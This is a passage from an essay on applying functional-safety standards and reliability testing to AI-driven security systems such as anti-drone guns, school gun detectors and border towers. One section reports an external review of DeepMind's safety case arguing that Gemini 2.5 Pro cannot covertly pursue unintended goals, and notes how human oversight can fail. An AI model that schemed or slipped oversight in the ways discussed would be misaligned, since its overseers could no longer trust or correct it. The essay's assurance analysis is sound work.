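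Security operators would do badly on this scale. The operator with the 20-second veto and the London officers would both fall into C3, so the makers of their systems would have to meet the same level as if nobody were watching. This seems roughly right, since a machine that replaced them would need to be only about twice as good.

Claims of good controllability also need checking. Under the standard's guidance, if 20 test drivers all control a failure, that is a basic indication that the failure is controllable. But this result gives 95 per cent confidence only that at least about 85 per cent of drivers would control it.

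The exposure scale would be useful in security because the military's software matrix, in MIL-STD-882E, has nothing like it. The matrix gives a gun-detecting camera system that analyses a million scenes a day the same index as one that analyses a hundred, although at equal accuracy the first produces 10,000 times as many false alerts.

ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A camera that mistakes a crisp packet for a gun may have no such fault, because its hardware and code are working as designed. The car industry deals with these cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the limits of systems that are working as intended. A security standard based on ISO 26262 alone would miss the most common errors in this field.

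### What an operator is worth in a chemical plant

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants quantify the operator's reliability. They work with two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. Their second editions appeared in 2010 and 2016, respectively, and both standards use four safety integrity levels.

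For a protective function that has to act at most once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers 0.0001 down to 0.00001.

Plant engineers often count an operator's response to an alarm as one layer of protection, alongside relief valves and automatic shutdowns. They conventionally assume that the operator fails at least one time in ten, so they can credit the response with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. IEC 61511 sets the same limit for any layer that depends on the plant's ordinary control system, which usually raises the alarm. A company that wants more credit has to design the alarm and the response as a safety function and provide evidence that supports the higher figure.

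The operator receives even this credit only with a clear alarm, a practised response, a source of information that does not fail when the rest of the system does, and enough time to act, which practitioners commonly put at ten minutes or more. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, and the symbol they saw came from the software they were meant to check, so they would have received no credit.

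#### A worked case

Suppose an automatic anti-drone gun guards a power station. About once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, its targeting software marks a rescue helicopter as a drone, and a separate automatic interlock is supposed to block the shot. The owner will tolerate 0.0001 such shootings a year, or one in 10,000 years. Neither IEC standard was meant for weapons, but the arithmetic is the same:

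*required failure probability = tolerable events ÷ (dangerous demands × chance the operator fails)*

If the operator gets full credit, the interlock's probability of failure can be at most 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.005, which falls in level 2. Without an operator, the limit is 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, which falls in level 3. The table also includes the operator with the 20-second veto.

| Operator | Chance the operator fails | Interlock may fail with probability | Level |
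|---|---|---|---|
| Earns the full credit | 0.10 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 20-second veto, recognises every error | 0.42 | 0.0012 | 2 |
| 20-second veto, recognises four in five | 0.54 | 0.0009 | 3 |
| None | 1 | 0.0005 | 3 |

An operator who recognises four errors in five does not lower the integrity level the owner's system must meet. If the owner assumed full credit for the operator and bought an interlock that just met the 0.005 target, the gun would fire at a helicopter about once in 1,900 years. That is more than five times the rate the owner agreed to tolerate, yet the system would still be compliant on paper.

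An automatic shutdown that triggers by mistake costs a chemical plant money but usually leaves it safe, whereas the gun's interlock may let a real drone reach the power station if it triggers by mistake. The owner therefore needs a second target for how often the interlock may block a correct shot, and a more cautious interlock will usually block correct shots more often.

It is also unclear whether a neural network could serve as the interlock. It would have to recognise at least 1,999 of every 2,000 helicopters that the targeting software had already misidentified, and showing this would take a great deal of testing. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. This advice covers only fault correction and is not a general ban on machine learning.

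### What the newer AI standards add

The older standards leave two questions open for AI: whether a learnt classifier can be part of a safety function, and what a person needs to take over from one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission have published a document on each question.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can handle class I with existing safety standards and class II with additional methods, but they know of no adequate set of methods for class III. The simple interlock on the anti-drone gun is a conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment, so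 engineers don't have to prove that the classifier itself is reliable.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers without setting requirements. The first part of its successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, was registered as a project in May 2024 and is to contain requirements. The second part offers guidance, and ISO/IEC says its scope includes machine learning and the ways security threats can make an AI system unsafe. This matters for security systems because intruders will try to fool them. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. In the meantime, buyers who want binding requirements for AI in a safety function have had to rely on the older standards.

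ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. Controllability here means that a person or another system can intervene in what the AI system is doing, whether or not the intervention would prevent harm. ISO 26262 uses the word in a different sense. The specification deals with observing the system's state, handing over control, the resources this takes, and what happens if the handover goes wrong.

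TS 8200 is a useful checklist for much of what went wrong in the earlier cases. A buyer could use it to demand that operators can see the system's mode, which might have helped the tactical director whose order set off the launch in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shoot-down. But unlike the older standards, TS 8200 has no integrity levels. A company can therefore show that its system accepts a stop command without knowing how much more reliable the system must be to make up for most stop commands arriving late.

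### Wrongful stops on a scale made for injuries

These standards all grade harm by injury or damage. IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment, while ISO 26262 covers only injury and damage to health. Many errors by security systems lead to a wrongful stop, search or arrest without causing injury or damage.

Under MIL-STD-882E, an analyst could still rate the Kenwood incident as serious, even though the police hurt nobody. Severity depends on what could happen, and analysts following the guide rate the most reasonable credible mishap. When officers point guns at teenagers, that mishap could be a death, which would make the hazard catastrophic.

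Shaun Thompson's case is harder to classify. A short stop over a false face match would likely cause lost time and humiliation, which would rate as negligible at most. A week in a cell would hardly rate higher, because lost working days count only when an injury or illness causes them. Fines and penalties count towards monetary loss only if they result from a mishap, and a wrongful arrest without injury is not a mishap.

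The rating then determines the amount of testing. For example, a gate might lock in anyone whose face matches a watch-list, with no one able to intervene in time. If the only foreseeable harm is a wrongful detention, the software gets index 4 at most, and its developer does not have to analyze the requirements, design or code.

One remedy is to add such harms to the severity scale. The right-hand column below is an illustration and does not come from any standard.

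| Severity | Physical harm in MIL-STD-882E | A possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Years in prison; deportation to a country where the person faces persecution |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability; at least three people in hospital | Days or weeks in custody |
| Marginal | An injury that costs a working day | An arrest and several hours in custody |
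| Negligible | A lesser injury | A brief stop |

If the locked gate could lead to days in custody, its software would move from index 4 to index 1, and the developer would have to do the full analysis. The scale would also give a police force a reason to keep effective human review, since a genuine independent check would move the software to a less demanding index. Lawmakers already treat AI as a possible danger to rights. The EU AI Act, for example, covers fundamental rights alongside health and safety.

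The Department of Defense already grades different kinds of harm on one scale, with a death and a $10 million loss in the same grade. It allows programmes to change the definitions with formal approval. Outside the military, the standard is voluntary, and a buyer such as a school or police force could write a wider scale into the contract.

Caution is justified because wrongful stops are harder to estimate than injuries. Engineers can estimate how many people a fault might injure, but whether a stop is wrongful depends partly on the law and on what the officers knew, and police can lawfully stop an innocent person. A scale could avoid this problem by counting time in custody and use of force against people the system misidentified, whether or not the officers acted lawfully.

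A harder problem is who accepts the remaining risk. Safety standards let an official decide that a low enough rate of harm is tolerable. That may be reasonable when the risk falls on soldiers operating their own equipment, but a police force that accepted a certain number of wrongful arrests a year would be accepting them on behalf of the people arrested. Someone might then cite the approval as a defence when one of those people complained. So a severity scale should never settle whether a detention was lawful, and somebody outside the force should have to approve the risk.

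The scale would also miss some objections. People who object to the scanning itself would object just as much if the London police's cameras never raised a false alert. Because the scale grades each error on its own, it also cannot show whether errors fall more heavily on one group, so analysts would have to test for that separately.

Finally, a scale that covered wrongful stops but not missed attacks would encourage developers to raise the alert threshold. This could reduce the number of serious errors recorded, but more real weapons would get past the cameras. On balance, the scale should include custody and force, because analysts can measure both and the present grades ignore most of the harm these systems do by mistake. It should also include missed weapons, graded by the deaths they could lead to, so that developers who change the threshold have to account for both kinds of error.

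## Showing that a system's errors are rare enough

The interlock on the anti-drone gun had to block at least 1,999 of every 2,000 shots at a helicopter. If its owner tested it in 2,000 trials and accepted it only if it blocked every shot, an interlock that fails twice as often as the owner allows would still have a 14 per cent chance of passing. Showing that a system errs no more than once in a given number of uses takes several times that number of trials, and the trials have to resemble the conditions in which the system will work.

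### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

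*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

By the rule of three, testers who run 3,000 trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. A claim of at most one wrongful action in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the interlock needs about 6,000.

If one trial fails, testers have to add the chance of exactly one failure:

*(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05*

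If a system fails once in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 4.74 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is no more than one in 10,000 therefore takes about 47,000 trials with one failure, or about 63,000 with two.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. Suppose the claim is that a system acts wrongly no more than once in 10,000 trials. A system with half that error rate, one in 20,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need an error rate about 28 times lower than the claimed rate. A buyer may therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

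After a failure, developers will want to fix the fault and start counting again. Restarting discards the failure along with the clean trials, so it can be less strict than it looks. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume the fix changed nothing. Under the rule of three, however, which approach is stricter depends on when the failure occurs. If it occurs at trial 5,000, keeping the record requires another 42,000 trials, compared with 30,000 after a restart. If it occurs at trial 25,000, keeping the record requires only about 22,000 more, so restarting is stricter. A cautious tester would use whichever number is larger.

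### Limits of reliability testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, calculates how long it would take to test software for the most critical jobs. If the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

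Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They allowed one exception, for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually do more work per input and someone has to check every answer. The anti-drone interlock is very slow in this sense, because it has to act only about once in five years. At a tenth of a second each, 6,000 simulated shots would take ten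 minutes, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the other side, by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that software with a clean record of length t₀ will run for a further time t without failing is

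*t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has made 30,000 decisions without an error has only an even chance of making the next 30,000 without one.

A maker's track record is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. Under a similar assumption of initial ignorance, if a company's last *n* products all met their reliability targets, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short, even if it is just like the others.

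#### Replies to the pessimists

The lowest failure probability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence the tester can collect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit, although some engineers took these results to mean that no one can demonstrate a probability below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. They also noted that there was still no agreement on what failure rate a buyer can infer from a developer's use of the practices in IEC 61508, so following those practices does not replace measuring the failure rate.

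Assessors can reduce the number of trials they need by using evidence from before the test. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a complete distribution of prior beliefs about the failure rate, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a remedy called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

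Suppose assessors are 90 per cent sure, before testing, that a system errs at most once in 100,000 trials, and claim to know nothing else. In the worst case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the error rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above one in 10,000. About 8,300 trials without an error would then make them 95 per cent confident that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000, instead of the usual 30,000. They would need about 33,000 if they were only 50 per cent sure at the start, and none if they were 95 per cent sure, so a buyer should ask where the initial confidence came from.

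A simpler design can provide some of that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs and small changes to products that people already trust, although they thought both helped less with software than with machinery. An interlock that blocks every shot near a helicopter's radio beacon has far fewer ways to go wrong than one that recognises helicopters in video, but it fails whenever the beacon does.

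Buyers can also ask for narrower claims. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For example, testers can check the claim that a system "detects a handgun held in plain view within ten metres of this entrance in daylight", but "detects guns" is too vague to check. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) concluded that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards therefore probably won't require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

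### Why security systems are harder to test

False alarms and misses need separate tests, the first using harmless objects and the second using real or staged threats. This table uses the gun cameras and the interlock from the earlier examples.

| Claim | What counts as a trial | Clean trials needed | Time in normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one false alarm per 100,000 harmless scenes | A harmless scene | 300,000 | 7 hours |
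| At most 5% of weapons missed | A weapon in view of a camera | 59 | 19 months |
| At most one in 2,000 shots at helicopters gets through | A helicopter that the gun has marked as a drone | 6,000 | 30,000 years |

The seven-hour figure is misleading because the trials are not independent. A camera that watches an empty corridor all night records nearly the same scene thousands of times. The number of independent trials might be closer to the number of different people, objects and lighting conditions the camera records, and a single day at one school includes few of those. The other two figures show that ordinary service provides little evidence about rare threats. Even 19 months would be enough only if someone discovered every weapon the cameras missed.

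#### Different places and seasons

A system's failure rate depends on the conditions in which it operates. Suppose an anti-drone system errs only in fog, where it fails once in every 100 trials. At a test site that is foggy 1 per cent of the time, its overall failure rate would be one in 10,000. On a coast that is foggy 20 per cent of the time, it would be one in 500, or 20 times as high.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Thirty conditions with two values each (such as wet or dry, day or night) give about a billion combinations. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of them.

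A detector can perform well in tests and still miss attackers whose guns never appear on its cameras. In January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old girl and then himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but did not detect the gun. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the company said he had not brandished it in view of any camera running the detection software. A test that included only guns in view of working detectors would not count this as a miss. If a detector recognises 95 per cent of visible guns but only half of attackers show a gun in view of a camera running the software, it detects 47.5 per cent of attackers.

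The other school, in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, a competing product, mistook a pupil's clarinet for a gun. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying anyone, so both the software and the human check presumably failed. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, notes that instruments and sports equipment can look like firearms. The principal's message to parents also warned about pupils pretending to have weapons, so a test with instruments held normally might not have caught the problem.

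These are single incidents, so they do not show how far accuracy drops between the laboratory and a school. To measure that, someone would have to run the same test in both places.

#### Software that changes

Test results apply to the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that a reliability claim needs testing on the same version of the software, with some new testing for each version. On a strict reading, a vendor that retrained its classifier every month would need another 30,000 clean trials each time.

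Researchers have looked for ways to reuse some evidence after a system changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites work that uses a vehicle's safe operation before a change to support claims about it afterwards, provided the assessor has reason to think the change was an improvement. The Department of Defense recommends separating critical from non-critical code, so that changes to non-critical code need less testing. This separation works well for a new menu on the operator's screen but doesn't help with a retrained neural network, because retraining can change how the network classifies almost anything.

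#### Opponents who choose the inputs

The rule of three applies only if the next input comes from the same source as the test inputs, and an opponent can make sure it does not. Suppose a tower's software usually misses people crawling under dark blankets, but its overall miss rate is only one in 1,000 because hardly anyone crosses the desert that way. If smugglers discover this, they can give everyone a blanket, and the miss rate for their groups may approach 100 per cent, even though the software has not changed and the original test may have been sound.

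The Department of Defense warns that small, clever changes to an input can deceive machine-learning components and that adversaries hide their plans and mislead observers. It recommends adversarial testing, in which a team tries to defeat the system, and repeating this after the system enters service. Such testing can show that a weakness exists, but if the team finds none, that may only be because it is less inventive than a real opponent, so the result does not establish a failure rate.

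### Building up evidence in stages

The Department of Defense published the guidebook in September 2025 for its own test teams. It says that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. This seems right for cases where an operator had no realistic chance to intervene. But the guidebook is guidance rather than a directive. It also warns that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them with government testers. Testers could then be responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do it, as operators were in the earlier cases.

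The guidebook covers military systems that act physically. It excludes decision aids that take no physical action and commercial products not meant for military use, so it would not cover a school's gun-detection cameras, though its methods could still be useful for them.

The guidebook accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, because serious failures can be very rare. Waiting for complete evidence can also lead to deaths. In one of its examples, commanders want to use a system in an imminent operation, where it might save lives, but testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions and it has already behaved in unintended ways. The guidebook does not say whether they should use it. The steps below cannot settle such cases, but they can reduce how often commanders face them.

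#### Simulation

Simulation lets testers try thousands of dangerous or rare situations without risk. They could vary the helicopter's type, height, heading and background, and check whether the interlock blocks the shot each time. The guidebook suggests starting with mostly simulated tests and gradually adding real equipment and people.

Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that doubts about the test equipment then become more important. The simulator may misrepresent the world, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may make mistakes. If the simulator never includes low sun shining into the camera, it provides no evidence about how the system performs in low sun, whether testers run it 6,000 times or six million. Testers can check the simulator by recreating a few hundred real flights and comparing the results, but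 this justifies trusting it only in conditions similar to those flights.

#### Running silently beside staff

In the next step, the system watches the real site and records what it would have done, while staff continue to make the decisions. Because the system does not act, it does not change the outcomes used to judge it. Once a system acts, a safe outcome does not show that the action was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad explain for vehicles that brake. If a school locks its doors and no attack follows, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the alarm was right.

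Silent running can also help estimate how many events both the staff and the software missed. Suppose staff spot 40 border crossings in a month, the software spots 45, and 36 appear on both lists. Staff found 36 of the software's 45, or 80 per cent. If they also found 80 per cent of all crossings, there were 50 in total. The two lists together contain 49 different crossings, so staff and software both missed about one.

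That estimate assumes that people and software miss different crossings. Both will probably do badly in fog, and then the real number of missed crossings is higher than the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with separately written programs, which tend to fail together on difficult inputs. Staged crossings give a better check because testers know about them in advance.

#### Staged deployment

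A buyer can then let the system act at a few sites and expand its use only while its record stays clean. Salako and Muhammad describe research on doing this for automated vehicles, where each period of safe operation helps justify a slightly more ambitious deployment.

Under the 1993 formula, a buyer with no other evidence can keep the chance of an error in the next stage at 5 per cent only by limiting that stage to one nineteenth as many decisions as the system has already made without error. After 30,000 error-free decisions, the system could make about 1,600 more before the next review. Doubling the record would take about 14 such stages, and the chance of at least one error along the way would still be about one half.

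Deploying the system in stages therefore mainly limits how many copies are running when the first error appears, so that the developer can fix it before it occurs at every site. It doesn't make that first error much less likely. The drawback is that sites waiting for the system go without whatever protection it offers.

#### Monitoring in service

Once the system is in use everywhere, its operators can track both false alarms and missed threats, but false alarms are easier to track. If a camera network's false alerts rose from 10 a day to 20, someone would notice within days. But if a weapon appeared every ten days and the share the network missed rose from 5 to 20 per cent, misses would rise from one every 200 days to one every 50. It might take most of a year for anyone to see a pattern, even if the operators learned of every miss.

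Staged threats can reveal the change sooner. Suppose testers carry a replica gun past the cameras 20 times a month, after warning the police. A system that misses 5 per cent of guns would miss at least four of the 20 in fewer than 2 per cent of months, so four misses are a good reason to investigate. A system that had deteriorated to missing 20 per cent would miss at least four in 59 per cent of months, giving testers an 83 per cent chance of catching the deterioration within two months.

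The records must also include the type of each error. A log that lists only "four errors" could mean four needless police calls or four missed guns. Salako and Muhammad found that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their analysis assumes that someone can determine the right answer in each case. Security agencies will often struggle to do so, because people who get past a tower unseen do not report it.

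#### A safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the interlock, the main claim might be that it blocks at least 1,999 of every 2,000 shots at helicopters at this power station. That claim would rest on others, each with its own evidence, that the sensor detects the helicopter, that the software recognises it and that the signal reaches the gun in time. A safety case also lists defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. If all the test flights took place in summer, for example, that would be a defeater until someone tested in winter.

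The developer usually writes the safety case and has an incentive to find it convincing, so an outside review can help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

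They found that the safety case did not define severe harm or make clear whether it covered only the model or also the tools attached to it. They also judged that tests of a system's outward behaviour cannot provide enough assurance for a high-stakes decision without supporting evidence about how the developer builds and manages the system.

Barrett and colleagues also objected that DeepMind relied on human oversight without justification. DeepMind had compared the model to an employee under normal supervision. They replied that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than an employee, can make the same mistake in many places at once, and can produce more output than people can review. Supervisors are also subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. One counterexample from Barrett and colleagues was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed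 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 despite ordinary human oversight.

The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and did not know whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. It also concerns a language model, which is a different product from a gun detector. But its warning about oversight applies directly to security systems. A safety case that relies on operators to veto wrong targets should include measurements of how many wrong targets they recognise and how many of their vetoes arrive in time.

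### What independent evidence exists

There is very little evidence about weapon detection in schools. Undark reports that a 2024 paper in the *Security Journal* found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in real settings such as schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote it, said the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that their success in the real world is still unknown. School shootings are rare enough that a useful system could operate for years without clearly preventing one, so the lack of evidence does not show that the products fail.

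Vendors' own figures leave out the error counts that a buyer most needs. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. A buyer cannot calculate a detection rate from this figure without the number of guns missed, or a positive predictive value without the number of false alerts. Jacobs reports that the company has released little public data on accuracy, false alarms or confirmed interventions, and that few independent evaluations exist. The Florida district with the clarinet incident, which pays $250,000 for the service, called the system an effective deterrent but would not say whether it had ever stopped a real threat.

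In 2022, a pupil in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through entrance scanners made by Evolv and later stabbed a classmate. The school replaced the scanners with metal detectors. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement that barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's scanners have also found weapons, including a loaded gun in a pupil's backpack in January 2025, so the dispute is about how often they work.

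A state education department could run a useful test of gun-detection cameras. Testers could carry replica guns past the cameras 300 times, in different schools and lighting. If the system detected the gun 285 times, its detection rate in those conditions would be 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 92 to 97 per cent. Testers could measure false alarms in the same schools by counting alerts over a normal month. The results would let schools compare products, though they would not show whether the cameras prevent shootings.

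The vendors that passed CBP's autonomy test for border towers had some outside scrutiny, but the public cannot tell from a pass how often their towers misclassify or miss people.

For each tower model, CBP could publish the number of staged crossings, misses and false alerts. It could give the results for particular sites and weather only to auditors and Congress, since publishing them might show smugglers where to cross.

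## Design limits and safe states for a system left on its own

When a factory robot detects a fault, it can usually cut its own power and wait for an engineer. Stopping is its safe state, a condition it can enter after a fault without causing unacceptable harm. Security systems can seldom stop so safely. If an anti-drone gun shuts down whenever its software cannot reliably identify a target, it avoids shooting a rescue helicopter by mistake but leaves the site undefended against the next drone. Anyone who learns how to trigger the shutdown can also disable the gun on purpose.

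### Doors that unlock and doors that stay locked

A fail-safe electric lock unlocks when it loses power, so a thief can get in by cutting the power. A fail-secure lock stays locked, which can trap people in the building during a fire.

A lock with a mechanical inside handle removes the conflict on many doors. The outside stays locked without power, but the handle always works, so people can leave and burglars cannot get in. This does not suit every door, because someone fleeing down a smoke-filled stairwell may need to get back onto another floor, and building codes often require stairwell doors to unlock during a fire.

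An attacker can also trigger the safe response. In 1998 a boy set off the fire alarm at Westside Middle School in Arkansas, and he and a friend shot at the people who came outside, killing five. The trick worked because leaving the building was the right response to a fire alarm.

A perimeter defence under attack has no safe state comparable to the inside handle. Suppose a power station has cameras, locked gates and an anti-drone gun, and the control room loses contact with all of them. If everything shuts down, attackers can disable the defences just by cutting a cable, much as Hamas disabled the remotely operated guns on the Gaza barrier. If everything carries on, the gun may fire at a police helicopter coming to help. The designer can treat the parts separately. The cameras can keep recording and the gates can stay locked from the outside, since neither is likely to kill anyone. For the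 gun, the designer has to decide in advance whether it would be worse to shut down during an attack or to fire at the wrong target.

### Weighing a wrongful action against doing nothing

Let *p* be the probability that a target is a real threat, *W* the harm of acting against a wrong target, and *M* the harm that acting against a real threat would prevent. Acting causes less expected harm than waiting when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when

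*p > W ÷ (W + M)*

If shooting down a helicopter would kill four people and stopping a drone would save one life on average, the gun should fire only if the target is more than 80 per cent likely to be a drone. In peacetime, perhaps one in 50 of the objects it targets is hostile, so it should hold fire. During a wave of attacks, the share might be 19 in 20, and holding fire would then lead to more deaths than firing.

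The same gun can therefore need a different safe state from one night to the next. A gun that has lost contact with its operators cannot reliably determine which state it needs, so people have to set the mode beforehand and decide how long it lasts.

The threshold is also only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If stopping a drone might save between a tenth of a life and ten lives, the threshold could be anywhere from 29 to 98 per cent. Owners who are that uncertain should look for a state in which neither error does much harm. The table lists some starting points.

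| System | Harm if it stops | Harm if it carries on unsupervised | A possible safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance tower | Nobody sees an injured person | Patrols act on uncorrected alerts | Store the images and send short alerts by a backup radio |
| Weapon-detecting camera | An attack begins without warning | Armed police respond to a false alert | Lock the outer doors and phone a named member of staff |
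| Patrol drone | It falls on someone | It leaves its area | Fly home by a fixed route, or land in a clear spot |
| Anti-drone gun | A drone reaches its target | It shoots down a helicopter | Hold fire, keep tracking and sound the alarm |
| Network defence | Malicious software spreads | A hospital loses its computers | Keep the last tested rules and restrict suspicious computers without isolating them |

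For the gun, holding fire suits peacetime. A base that expects a drone attack may reasonably choose differently.

### Limits that hold without an operator

Designers can also limit in advance what a system can do. These limits work even if nobody notices an error, because they apply to right and wrong actions alike. For the same reason, they will sometimes block a needed action.

Limits on area and time are the easiest to enforce. A metal stop can keep a gun from pointing towards a hospital's landing pad, however the software classifies an object there. A timer can disarm the gun during the hours when crop-spraying aircraft work nearby. An attacker who knows about either limit will come from the blocked direction or at the blocked hour, so owners should keep the details secret and protect those directions and hours some other way.

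A cap on the number of actions helps most when errors come in bunches, as software errors often do. A hospital with 5,000 computers might let its network defence isolate no more than 100 an hour without a person's approval. A faulty rule that flagged every computer would disconnect 2 per cent of them before someone had to approve any more. But a real infection could keep spreading after the system reached the cap and waited for approval. A gun capped at three shots has a similar weakness, since an attacker can use up the shots with three cheap decoys.

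Limits on the type of action require a system to try reversible steps before irreversible ones. An anti-drone system might jam a drone's radio for ten seconds before shooting at it. Jamming is only partly reversible, because it can bring a drone down or disrupt other radios. The delay also lets a drone flying at 15 metres a second get 150 metres closer.

Requiring two sensors to agree before using force can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each sensor mistakes one harmless object in 100 for a threat and detects 95 per cent of real threats. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one harmless object in 10,000, though the pair will miss nearly 10 per cent of real threats instead of 5. But if half the objects that fool one sensor also fool the other, the false-alarm rate falls only to one in 200. A radar and a camera are therefore a better pair than two cameras, which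 are more likely to be fooled by the same objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor because copies of the same learnt component tend to share its faults.

A list of friendly objects can block an attack even when the classifier identifies a target with high confidence. Checking an object against the list is quick, and simple enough to test thoroughly. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, and the friendly object has to identify itself. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had never loaded the codes for one of the two identification systems. An enemy may also copy a friendly signal.

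### When the link is lost

A system should have less authority once its operators can no longer stop it. One way to do this is to make its permission to use force expire unless the control room renews it. The control room sends a renewal every few seconds, and if none arrives within, say, 30 seconds, the system may no longer use force but can keep watching and recording.

The right expiry time depends on how long the link's interruptions usually last. If most last under 20 seconds, a 30-second limit lets the system work through them, whereas a 10-second limit would repeatedly disarm it needlessly. A longer limit also gives an unsupervised system more time to act wrongly. Whatever the limit, an attacker who can jam the link for longer will disarm the system. To reduce this risk, the owner can add a buried cable, post guards nearby, or authorise the system in advance to defend itself for a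 fixed period, within the legal limits on weapons that act alone.

When a drone loses its control link, common settings make it fly home, land or circle until the link returns. Flying straight home may take it across the approach to an airport, landing may put it on a motorway, and circling works only until the battery runs low. The crew should therefore choose the setting before each flight and tell anyone else monitoring the airspace, since another agency's defences can misidentify a drone flying home on its own as an intruder.

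### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also let a complex controller handle most of the operation while a simple monitor enforces its limits. This is called run-time assurance, and the usual design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while they ran.

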